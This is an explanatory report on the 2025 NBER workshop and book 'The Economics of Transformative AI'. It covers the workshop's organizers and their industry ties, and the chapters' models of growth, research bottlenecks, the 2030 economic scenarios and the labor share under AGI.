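# The 2025 NBER Workshop on the Economics of Transformative AI

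## What was the workshop, who was behind it, and how did it differ from earlier NBER conferences on AI?

The Economics of Transformative AI Workshop was a meeting of economists at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists, hosted it. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The organizers told the authors to assume that such AI exists and to work out what follows in their own fields. The workshop produced sixteen papers, which the University of Chicago Press has since published as a book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with a critic's comment after each paper.

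The NBER is a private nonprofit based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with more than 1,900 affiliated economists. It holds about 150 conferences a year, and its business cycle committee determines when American recessions begin and end. According to the NBER's *History*, Malcolm Rorty, a telephone-company executive, and Nachum Stone, a socialist labor organizer, led its founding in 1920. They disagreed about most economic policy but agreed that there were too few facts to argue from. The founders barred NBER studies from recommending policies, and that rule still holds. The first NBER project measured the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers. The labor share can fall while wages rise if other incomes rise faster, a distinction that matters a good deal for the 2025 papers on work.

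### Sponsors and format

Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organized the workshop. The NBER scheduled 20 minutes for each author to present, 10 for a discussant (the economist assigned to comment on the paper) and 20 for questions.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the event through the NBER's Digital Economics and Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The economist Shane Greenstein founded the initiative with Sloan money, and Catherine Tucker of MIT and Avi Goldfarb of Toronto now lead it, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek note in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

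Sloan's money for the workshop came from a general grant of $974,520 to merge two NBER working groups, one on digitization that dated from 2010 and one on AI that dated from 2017 (Sloan Foundation, 2023). The grant's three-year plan listed the nature of work, the politics of digital technology, and competition and innovation, but not human-level AI. The same grant also helped pay for the NBER's regular AI conference in 2023. The workshop's premise therefore seems to have come from the organizers, not Sloan.

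### The charge to the authors

Brynjolfsson opened the workshop by asking the participants to "suspend disbelief". He said that existing AI was impressive, but asked them to start from much more powerful AI that might arrive within a few years. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Agrawal and colleagues take this to mean millions of AI systems, each at least as good as the most brilliant people at almost every kind of thinking, and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

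The definition covers only thinking. It leaves open whether machines can also drive, nurse or run a laboratory, and how much compute (the computing capacity to run AI systems) the country of geniuses would have. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the work that people do, regardless of its effect on the economy.

Because the papers assume that transformative AI arrives, the authors did not have to debate when it will, but the papers are also not evidence that it is coming. A reader who thinks it is fifty years away can accept every derivation without changing any plans. In defense of the work, the organizers argue only that the probability is above zero and the stakes are very high, which they think is enough to justify it.

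The NBER's rule also shaped the book, whose last part offers what the editors call policy frameworks "but, in accordance with NBER guidelines, no policy recommendations". In practice, an author may show what a tax on AI would do under given assumptions but may not urge a government to adopt it. The difference can be slight. One chapter is titled "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?", and the editors themselves credit the chapter on taxation with "concrete policy solutions".

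### The 2017 conference

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Joshua Gans, also of Toronto, organized the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, held in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017. The program, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), covers innovation, productivity, privacy, trade, market design and income distribution, and includes a dinner panel of three AI researchers, one of whom was Geoffrey Hinton. The conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, came out in 2019.

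Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb supplied the best-known idea of that period. They treated AI as a fall in the price of prediction, by which they meant using available data to fill in missing data. A bank predicts whether a borrower will repay, and a doctor predicts which disease is causing a patient's symptoms. As prediction gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the things used alongside it become more valuable, above all human judgment about which outcomes are worth having. People therefore keep an important job in their account. The 2025 charge included no such role for people, since a system better than the brightest minds in virtually every cognitive domain presumably has good judgment too.

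The NBER's later annual AI conferences mostly covered AI as it existed at the time. The 2020 conference included papers on hiring, on how people choosing health insurance respond to algorithms, and on how companies write their disclosures when machines will read them. The 2023 program included a study of errors feeding back into Zillow's automated house-price estimates. These papers studied deployed systems, while the 2025 workshop considered how AI far more capable than today's would affect things like the tax base.

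Agrawal and colleagues present the 2025 volume as a response to changes in AI since 2019. They write that AI then meant narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks, and that general-purpose language models and AI agents have since arrived. This describes the technology fairly but overstates how much the economics has changed, because the 2017 conference program already included the most extreme scenario.

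### What Aghion, Jones and Jones had already done

Two days before the Toronto conference, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones finished a draft that discussed "singularities" and "superintelligence." The full version of their *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* models the economy as a large set of tasks, with capital doing the automated ones and labor the rest. It then examines what happens when every task is automated.

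If machines can do every task in producing goods, output becomes Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital and A is the level of technology. Output then grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Because A keeps rising, the growth rate of output also rises without limit, though it is finite at any given time. This is called a Type I explosion.

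Automating research has a stronger effect. In the simplest version of their model, new ideas arrive at the rate dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where A is the stock of ideas and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which they call Type II. For example, if φ = ½ and A starts at 1, A reaches 4 after 1 unit of time, 16 after 1.5 and 400 after 1.9, and it grows without bound as time approaches 2.

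They also showed that a Type II explosion can happen without full automation or a self-improving machine if tasks can substitute for one another easily enough. In that version, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, growth explodes once a large enough share of tasks in production and in research is automated.

They then set out objections, which have held up better than the explosion scenarios. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may also get scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones, so that φ is negative and growth slows even if machines do all the research. In their fishing analogy, AI might fix the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". Another objection draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that growth ultimately depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Such a task or input is a bottleneck, because it limits overall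 growth when it does not expand with the rest.

Bottlenecks can severely limit how much AI raises output. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (with the model's substitution parameter ρ at −1), and a superintelligence makes half of them infinitely productive while the other half stay as they were, total output only doubles. Aghion and his coauthors cite computing as a warning, because machine calculation has sped up by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War and economic growth has not accelerated.

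Full automation was already a topic in NBER economics before the 2025 workshop, and the workshop's most frequent counterargument also dates from 2017. This paper was not quite the only precedent. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz spoke in Toronto on "worker-replacing technological change", and the 2023 program had a paper on growth versus existential risk. Thirteen people on the 2017 program, counting its organizers, are authors or discussants in the 2025 volume, including both Joneses.

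The 2025 workshop started from the extreme case, which in 2017 had filled one section of a long paper, after the authors had fitted AI into two centuries of ordinary automation. In the published chapter, Aghion and colleagues say the advantage of that earlier approach is that historical experience can discipline the model. The 2025 authors had to start beyond what the historical record covers. That let specialists in fields such as antitrust and statistics work on a question that had mostly been studied by growth theorists, but it left them with less data to check their conclusions against.

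In the opening, Agrawal linked the workshop to the 2017 conference by reading from remarks the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had given there. Kahneman had called the brain a computer made of meat and added that "there is no magic there".

The older series also continues. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues (2024) edited a volume on AI in health care, and the same four editors followed it with *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

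### From online chapters to a book

The NBER put the chapters of Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026) online from autumn 2025, a year before the hardback, so the same book is cited under both years. The NBER's citation for chapter 5, Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), gives "University of Chicago Press, 2025", and many people cite the whole volume that way. The hardback had a publication date of 21 September 2026, and the economics catalog IDEAS lists it under that year.

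The sixteen chapters fall into five parts, according to Chicago Reference's *The Economics of Transformative AI*:

| Part | Chapter | Authors | Comment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations | 1. Genius on Demand | Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb | Garicano |
| | 2. Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development | Benjamin Jones | Hall |
| | 3. Making AI Count | Coyle, Poquiz | Corrado |
| II. Markets and firms | 4. Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare | Athey, Scott Morton | Tucker |
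| | 5. An Economy of AI Agents | Hadfield, Koh | Bryan |
| | 6. The Coasean Singularity? | Shahidi, Rusak, Manning, Fradkin, Horton | Rothschild |
| | 7. Transformative AI and Firms | Chatterji, Rock, Talamàs | Stuart |
| III. Labor and welfare | 8. How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement? | Manning, Aguirre | Papanikolaou |
| | 9. We Won't Be Missed | Restrepo | Thompson, Lashkari, Maghzian |
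| | 10. What Is There to Fear in a Post-AGI World? | Stevenson | Marinescu |
| | 11. Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium | Ludwig, Mullainathan, Pink, Rambachan | Nagaraj |
| IV. Knowledge and its risks | 12. AI's Use of Knowledge in Society | Brynjolfsson, Hitzig | Goldfarb |
| | 13. Science in the Age of Algorithms | Mullainathan, Rambachan | Agrawal, McHale, Oettl |
| | 14. The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem | Stiglitz, Ventura-Bolet | Li |
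| V. Policy and the long term | 15. Public Finance in the Age of AI | Korinek, Lockwood | Weinzierl |
| | 16. How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk? | Charles Jones | Chevalier |

(The Manning of chapter 6 is Benjamin Manning; Sam Manning wrote chapter 8.) All three organizers contributed a chapter, and both leaders of the sponsoring initiative served as discussants. A fairly small group was therefore commenting on one another's work, though the comments are often sharp.

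### The research agenda and a near-namesake

Alongside the volume, the organizers wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025), which lists nine "Grand Challenges": growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (economic relations between states), the flow of information, safety, human well-being, and the dynamics of the transition. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a version in 2026.

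The agenda has grown from eight topics to nine since its first draft, which Korinek (2024) described in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his own research. The added topic is transition dynamics, meaning how an economy adjusts to transformative AI and who bears the losses along the way. The volume covers the nine topics unevenly. No chapter takes geoeconomics as its main subject, and the nearest is Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's, on countries that import their AI.

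A second collection has almost the same name. On 11 December 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, released *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), subtitled "The Economics of Transformative AI". According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), all three workshop organizers edited it with Daniel Susskind and Alex Pentland. It has 21 essays for general readers, and its contributors include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and philosopher Nick Bostrom.

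Several workshop authors also wrote for *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*, which is the first place to look for their policy views because the NBER's rule against policy recommendations did not apply there. Agrawal and Gans again imagined a sudden supply of genius and argued that regulatory "sandboxes" and "holidays" could help organizations adapt, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025).

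### The organizers and their ties to industry

Agrawal holds the Geoffrey Taber Chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management and helped lead the NBER's earlier AI project. Brynjolfsson has worked for years on why new technology is slow to appear in productivity figures, including in a 2017 paper with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

Korinek has the longest record on transformative AI itself. He argues that land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution and that labor has been the bottleneck since, which is why wages rose so much. If machines can reproduce human intelligence, he argues, labor would no longer be the bottleneck. He directs EconTAI, a research initiative on transformative AI at UVA Darden.

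All three have links to the industry they study. In his NBER disclosures, dated March 2026, Agrawal lists board seats at Genpact and Sanctuary, shares in technology companies, speaking and consulting fees, and pay as director of the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto program for start-ups. The lab also sponsored the NBER's 2020 conference. Brynjolfsson discloses that his Stanford lab gets some of its money from industry and that he was paid for some of his more than 400 talks.

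Korinek's tie is the closest. Three months before the workshop, Anthropic named him as one of ten people on its Economic Advisory Council (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). In March 2026 he joined the company's economic research team, on leave from Virginia, to lead work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had hired Zoë Hitzig, who coauthored chapter 12 with Brynjolfsson and had previously worked at OpenAI. Aaron Chatterji, an author of chapter 7, is OpenAI's chief economist, on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review.

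Bias is a greater concern in the assumptions than in the derivations, because assumptions are easier to slant and anyone can redo the algebra. The main assumption came from the head of an AI company, and the authors received it with their instructions. But an AI company would be unlikely to commission several of the chapters. Athey and Scott Morton examine how suppliers with market power could leave importing countries worse off, and Charles Jones puts a monetary value on the risk of extinction.

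Since the workshop, the organizers have turned to advocacy outside the NBER. On 13 July 2026, they and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, released a public statement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories warn of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, and call on policymakers to start building the institutions to deal with it.

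## How much would growth and discovery speed up?

Most of the workshop authors who studied growth and research were less sure of such fast change than the signatories of the July 2026 statement. They assumed the country of geniuses would exist, as the organizers had asked, and then examined how much work the geniuses would have and what they would have to wait for.

### Geniuses and routine workers

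*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge as a paralegal applies precedent, and geniuses, who work out new answers. The idea comes from a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who instantly solved a puzzle by summing an infinite series instead of using an easy trick.

Their model places every question on a line from 0 to 1. Only the question at the midpoint has a known answer. Neighboring questions have similar answers, so the known answer helps less as the distance d from the midpoint grows. A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − d/q, where q is the distance beyond which the worker does better not to answer. A genius can answer any question exactly, but the cost rises with the square of the distance. The genius's answer is therefore worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how costly new knowledge is.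 A manager decides who gets which question.

Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2. At a distance of 0.1, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.6 and a genius's is worth 0.98, so using a genius adds 0.38. At 0.25, the routine worker is useless and the genius adds 0.875. At 0.5, the greatest distance, the genius adds only 0.5 because the work is so costly. A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions near the point where routine workers become useless, rather than to the most distant ones.

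The model then adds an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are at best as efficient as the human ones. In the short run, the manager leaves routine workers' questions with them. Human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest, and AI takes the questions they leave and those that nobody answered before. In the long run, the manager reassigns all the questions, and AI also takes over all the routine work if its η is no higher than 1/q². In the example that limit is 16, so routine workers would keep any jobs only if AI were more than eight times as inefficient as a human genius.

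This result largely follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, q is below 0.5, so 1/q² is always above 4, and AI with an η above 4 would not be worth using on the most distant questions. Any AI good enough to use on the whole line therefore displaces every routine worker. The model also has no wages and no price for compute, so routine workers cannot keep their jobs by being cheaper than AI.

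The way firms organize work may limit growth in the short run. In their introduction to the volume, Agrawal and colleagues note that firms have designed most workflows so that nobody needs to solve a hard problem. An insurer that handles thousands of claims a day, for example, has procedures that rarely require a genius. More geniuses are worth little to it until it redesigns the work to give them harder problems. In a later essay, which Wladawsky-Berger summarizes, Agrawal and Gans expect firms to need pilots and audits to learn which of AI's proposals work in practice. In the meantime, firms may have more genius available than they can use.

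### What would still be scarce?

Garicano (2025), the discussant, supplied the missing prices in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs and asks what stays scarce once AI is everywhere. The answer depends on whether AI can finish a job with no human step, which he calls autonomy, and on whether there is more compute than problems to use it on.

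If compute is scarcer than problems, it has a price, and people can earn a living by reducing how much is used. If compute is plentiful and AI is autonomous, compute becomes free, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and whoever owns the problems gets the income. If compute is plentiful but every job still needs a person, workers get all the income and their wages become more similar.

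Garicano's example of the last case is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model beat them on some benchmarks. But in September 2025 Garicano wrote that radiologists' pay was at a record high because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person in every job.

He then lets entrepreneurs create new problems for AI to solve. Each problem has a packaging cost, his term for the expense of specifying the job, finding the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If AI produces 0.9 of value on an average problem and packaging costs 0.3, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again and rents for 0.6. If packaging costs 0.9 or more, they stop creating problems. So people would become as redundant as horses only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than the available problems can use,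 and packaging costs too much for entrepreneurs to create more.

This is a useful correction, but it relies on the packaging cost staying the same however many problems entrepreneurs create. They would presumably start with the easy ones, which would raise the cost over time. AI might also do some of the packaging, which would lower it.

Neither model can show how fast knowledge would grow. The geniuses in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model answer one question at a time, and their answers never add to the shared stock of knowledge.

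### Why research waits for its slowest tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, does model the growth of knowledge. He treats research as a large set of tasks and combines them with this rule:

dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells, and r(j) is how much they get done at task j. The integral runs over all the tasks, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how much past progress helps, as in the 2017 paper by Aghion and his coauthors, but they wrote it as 1 + φ. The important parameter is θ, which sets how much poor performance on one task holds back the others. If θ were 1, the bracket would be an ordinary average, and doing well at one task could make up for doing badly at another. At −1 it is a harmonic mean, in which the smallest values matter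 most.

The harmonic mean is easiest to understand in terms of time. Suppose a project has ten sequential tasks that each take a month. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project takes five months, so research goes twice as fast, and making the AI even better at those five tasks adds no further speed. If AI makes nine of them instantaneous, research goes ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

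The example holds the effort on each task fixed, but Jones lets the laboratory move money between tasks, which raises the ceilings. At θ = −1, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI cannot speed up. If half the tasks become free, the lab can spend twice as much on the other half and work four times as fast. If 90 percent become free, it can work a hundred times as fast.

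Jones assumes that research now spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, the human tasks would still limit progress to 2.25 times its current speed. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit would be 4 times, and if it took over 90 percent of them, 225 times. But many research machines are microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI did only half of the machine tasks and none of the human ones, even infinite intelligence would speed up progress by only 44 percent.

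The larger figures apply where more spending can speed up the remaining work. A lab can buy more microscopes, but more money can't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

### Breadth and brilliance

Jones counts AI as transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. At θ = −1, no level of intelligence achieves that until AI does about half of the tasks that people now do in research. At 60 percent, research machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent only about 10 times, so automating another fifth of the tasks has the same effect as a tenfold gain in ability. If more than half of these research tasks have to happen away from a computer, the country of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold.

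Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. They did this by comparing people on research teams, so applying the number to machines is a large extrapolation. Jones also cites his own field, economics, as evidence for −1. A computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime, but economics has not sped up by a similar factor.

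The model predicts very different results by field. Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where nearly every task is thinking. Evidence from mathematics supports him so far. In 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite its apparent resolution as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Jones contrasts this with drug development, where the AI system AlphaFold transformed protein structure prediction, but designing a drug involves many other steps and has not sped up much.

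His rule also affects how to read AI test scores. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is an ordinary average. A model that scores 90 percent looks nearly finished, but in work where one mistake can ruin the project, the 10 percent it gets wrong may decide the outcome.

According to Jones, the discussant, Hall (2025), looked at particle physics, where computing has vastly improved some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people, so the share of tasks that AI covers can change. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in the example above but someone has to spend a month checking its output, the research takes two months instead of one and goes five times as fast instead of ten times.

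These multiples describe the initial jump. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for productivity as a whole, so the growth rate would fall back somewhat as the easier discoveries ran out. Baumol's bottleneck also applies outside the lab, to whole industries.

Jones therefore doubts that a tenfold speed-up is likely, but points out that a much smaller one would still matter a great deal. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

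### Hunches, and gains that GDP may miss

Two other chapters suggest that this sort of calculation could come out too low. Agrawal and colleagues report that Mullainathan and Rambachan show how algorithms can turn a researcher's hunch into a hypothesis precise enough to test. Agrawal and colleagues think this may speed up discovery in ways that Jones's bottlenecks do not capture. But it could also be just one more automated task, since a lab that already has more hypotheses than it can test gains little from having more.

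Coyle and Poquiz argue that GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses free digital goods and improvements in personalized services. If a student replaces a paid tutor with a free AI one that is just as good, GDP falls but the student is no worse off. They propose broader measures of welfare and data collected in real time. By their argument, all the growth figures below could understate how much better off people are.

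### Three scenarios for 2030

The workshop papers mostly avoid dates, but two contributors to the volume supplied some a year later. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the American economy up to 2030 for Anthropic, where Korinek now works. (Jones is Charles Jones, who wrote the volume's chapter on existential risk.) They assume how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it helps with each task and how often it replaces the worker, and then calculate the results. Their model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which again gives a harmonic mean.

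In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4 percent of tasks in 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers (a group that includes managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher.

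The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came out close to the middle scenario.

The labor shares for the two milder scenarios in this table come from *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The last row is the product of the first two.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
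| GDP, with the no-AI level as 100 | 101.6 | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Labor share (now about 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, on the same scale as GDP | 60.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 |

In the extreme case, the labor share falls by a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.45, and GDP rises by about a third. Workers' total income barely changes, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, considers this the central point because it shows that the labor share can collapse without workers as a whole earning less. Capital income ends up 81.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, according to the website The State of AI.

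The bottom row shows that capital owners receive most of the gain by 2030 in every scenario, from about three-quarters in the modest one to all of it in the extreme one. This is because the horizon is short. Over the long run in this kind of model, firms can always build more machines, so competition brings the return on capital back to normal and the gains go to wages. Before 2030, firms cannot build fast enough, so existing owners earn more on their capital. The result is therefore temporary, and it depends on the assumption about how quickly firms can add capital.

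Even if the total stays stable, a large amount of income would also shift from office workers to everyone else. In the extreme scenario, replacing the pay lost in cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP. Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than this figure implies, because over ten years many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. He concedes that this would not help much by 2030.

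Faster discovery accounts for almost none of the 15 percent. In all three scenarios, AI's help with research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. They also leave out robots, financial crises and the risk that unemployed workers stop spending.

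### The case for 4 to 5 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI's abilities are already exploding, but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast. Their argument does not cover 2080 or 2100, when results like Restrepo's, in which output eventually grows in line with compute, might apply.

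Most people would consider it a lot for the country to become twice as rich in 15 years, and that takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, the country would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, because automation removes labor as a bottleneck. But in their view this requires five things to hold together:

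- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, even as it gets cheap, and not shift to messy jobs, personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the value.
- AI has to automate research and make technology itself advance explosively.

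The first two seem least likely to happen on time, and the second is Baumol's bottleneck again. The fifth is less necessary than they suggest. Korinek and colleagues get 15 percent growth in 2030 with hardly any contribution from research, by assuming that AI takes over office work very quickly. Fast automation and enough demand may be sufficient for one or two years of double-digit growth, but decades of it would probably need research as well.

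Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Their bet is much safer than their argument implies, because even the extreme scenario, in which total GDP grows 15.4 percent in the final year, would barely put it at risk.

### Productivity so far

The best recent evidence on actual productivity comes from Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026. They found that AI's effect on productivity across the American economy still appears small. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of that to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Spending on data centers has surged and more firms are using AI, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely.

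Small effects in mid-2026 are consistent with both the modest and the extreme scenario, since almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities improve, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it raises those firms' productivity.

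## What would happen to jobs, wages and the tax base?

In the 2030 scenarios, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, while the economy is up to a third larger. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how this gap develops in the long run. In its model, wages always stay above zero, but workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist and has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

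### Two premises and two kinds of work

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. He assumes that AGI arrives and that the supply of compute, though limited at any moment, grows without end. He counts the energy machines use for physical work as part of compute, and assumes that computers can control whatever hardware that work needs.

The definition even covers work that seems to need a person. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that never tires, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. Even if making up for the missing human touch took an enormous amount of compute, therapy would still meet the definition because the amount is finite, whether or not anyone thought it worth paying for.

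He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if its amount or price must rise without limit for the economy to keep growing. His likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and moving goods. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within limits. He suggests literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

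### Why pay stops following growth

In most economic models, machines make workers more valuable. An excavator is useless without a driver, so a better excavator makes the driver's time more valuable. Restrepo's main result is that this stops being true once AI can do all the bottleneck work.

Suppose only people did one bottleneck task. As compute grew, the rest of the economy would expand while the output of that task stayed the same, so its price would rise. Eventually the price would exceed the cost of doing the task with compute, and firms would automate it. This would happen even if humans and AI each began by specializing in what they do relatively best, as David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage seems to recommend, because a fixed number of people cannot supply a bottleneck task to an economy that grows without end.

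Once compute does at least part of every bottleneck task, people and compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. Say that an hour of a nurse's work would take 50 units of compute. A nurse who works that hour frees 50 units for use elsewhere, just as if the economy had 50 more units. Labor and compute therefore add up instead of multiplying each other. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

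Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A settles at a constant because Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

The nurse's pay is 50 × A, the value of the compute that the nurse saves. AI could do the job, but the compute it would need has other uses, so the nurse still earns something. Workers earn the most by doing whichever of their tasks would take AI the most compute.

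Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is human work measured in units of compute and Q is the compute that machines supply. Suppose H is 100 and each unit of compute produces one unit of output (A = 1). When machines supply 100 units, output is 200 and workers get half of it. When machines supply 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and workers get 1 percent. Their total pay is 100 in both cases, so the owners of compute receive the entire increase when output grows fiftyfold.

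If some work is supplementary and stays with people, the formula gives an upper limit on labor's share. People who do such work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate it. Restrepo attributes this to the large number of people available for the work, which keeps their pay too low to justify using compute instead.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the 1 percent case is far off. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have roughly 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If compute doubled every year, it would match the brains in 16 to 23 years, and the labor share would then be one half. This is only a rough scale, because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job. For the very long run, he cites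 an estimate of 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human share negligible on any assumption.

Pay levels off only in the version of the model without scientific progress. In another version, Restrepo lets AI do research, and better technology multiplies all output, including the part produced by people. Suppose compute grows by 30 percent a year and technology by 10 percent. Wages then grow by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent, so the labor share still tends to zero even as workers keep getting richer.

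In their introduction to the volume, Agrawal and colleagues correctly describe Restrepo's result as labor's *share* approaching zero. Later they credit him with demonstrating that "labor income approaches zero", which he does not do. Some press coverage also treats his suggestion that firms may never automate much of today's work as a finding, but he calls it an "intriguing possibility". He proves only that some supplementary work may stay with people, and he does not estimate how much of today's work is supplementary.

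### Would workers gain overall?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If 1 percent of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. If their combined pay in the AI economy fell below the value of that output, somebody could profit by setting up such a zone, so in a competitive economy their pay could not stay that low.

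The argument implies only that total wages hold up, so individual workers can still lose a great deal. How they lose depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford the compute, and workers gradually shift to their remaining tasks while total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a worker whose last unautomated task is a bottleneck may be earning a large premium because nobody else can do it. When an algorithm for that task appears, the worker's pay falls at once to the cost of the compute needed to do it.

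In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers might lose in going from there to full automation. The discussants point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth, a possibility Restrepo rules out by assuming competitive markets.

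They also object to the assumption of constant returns to scale. Rare earth minerals may limit growth no matter how much compute there is. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward things like health care and education. They also have enough of some goods and want others mainly because their neighbors lack them. Doubling all work would then not double the benefit to people.

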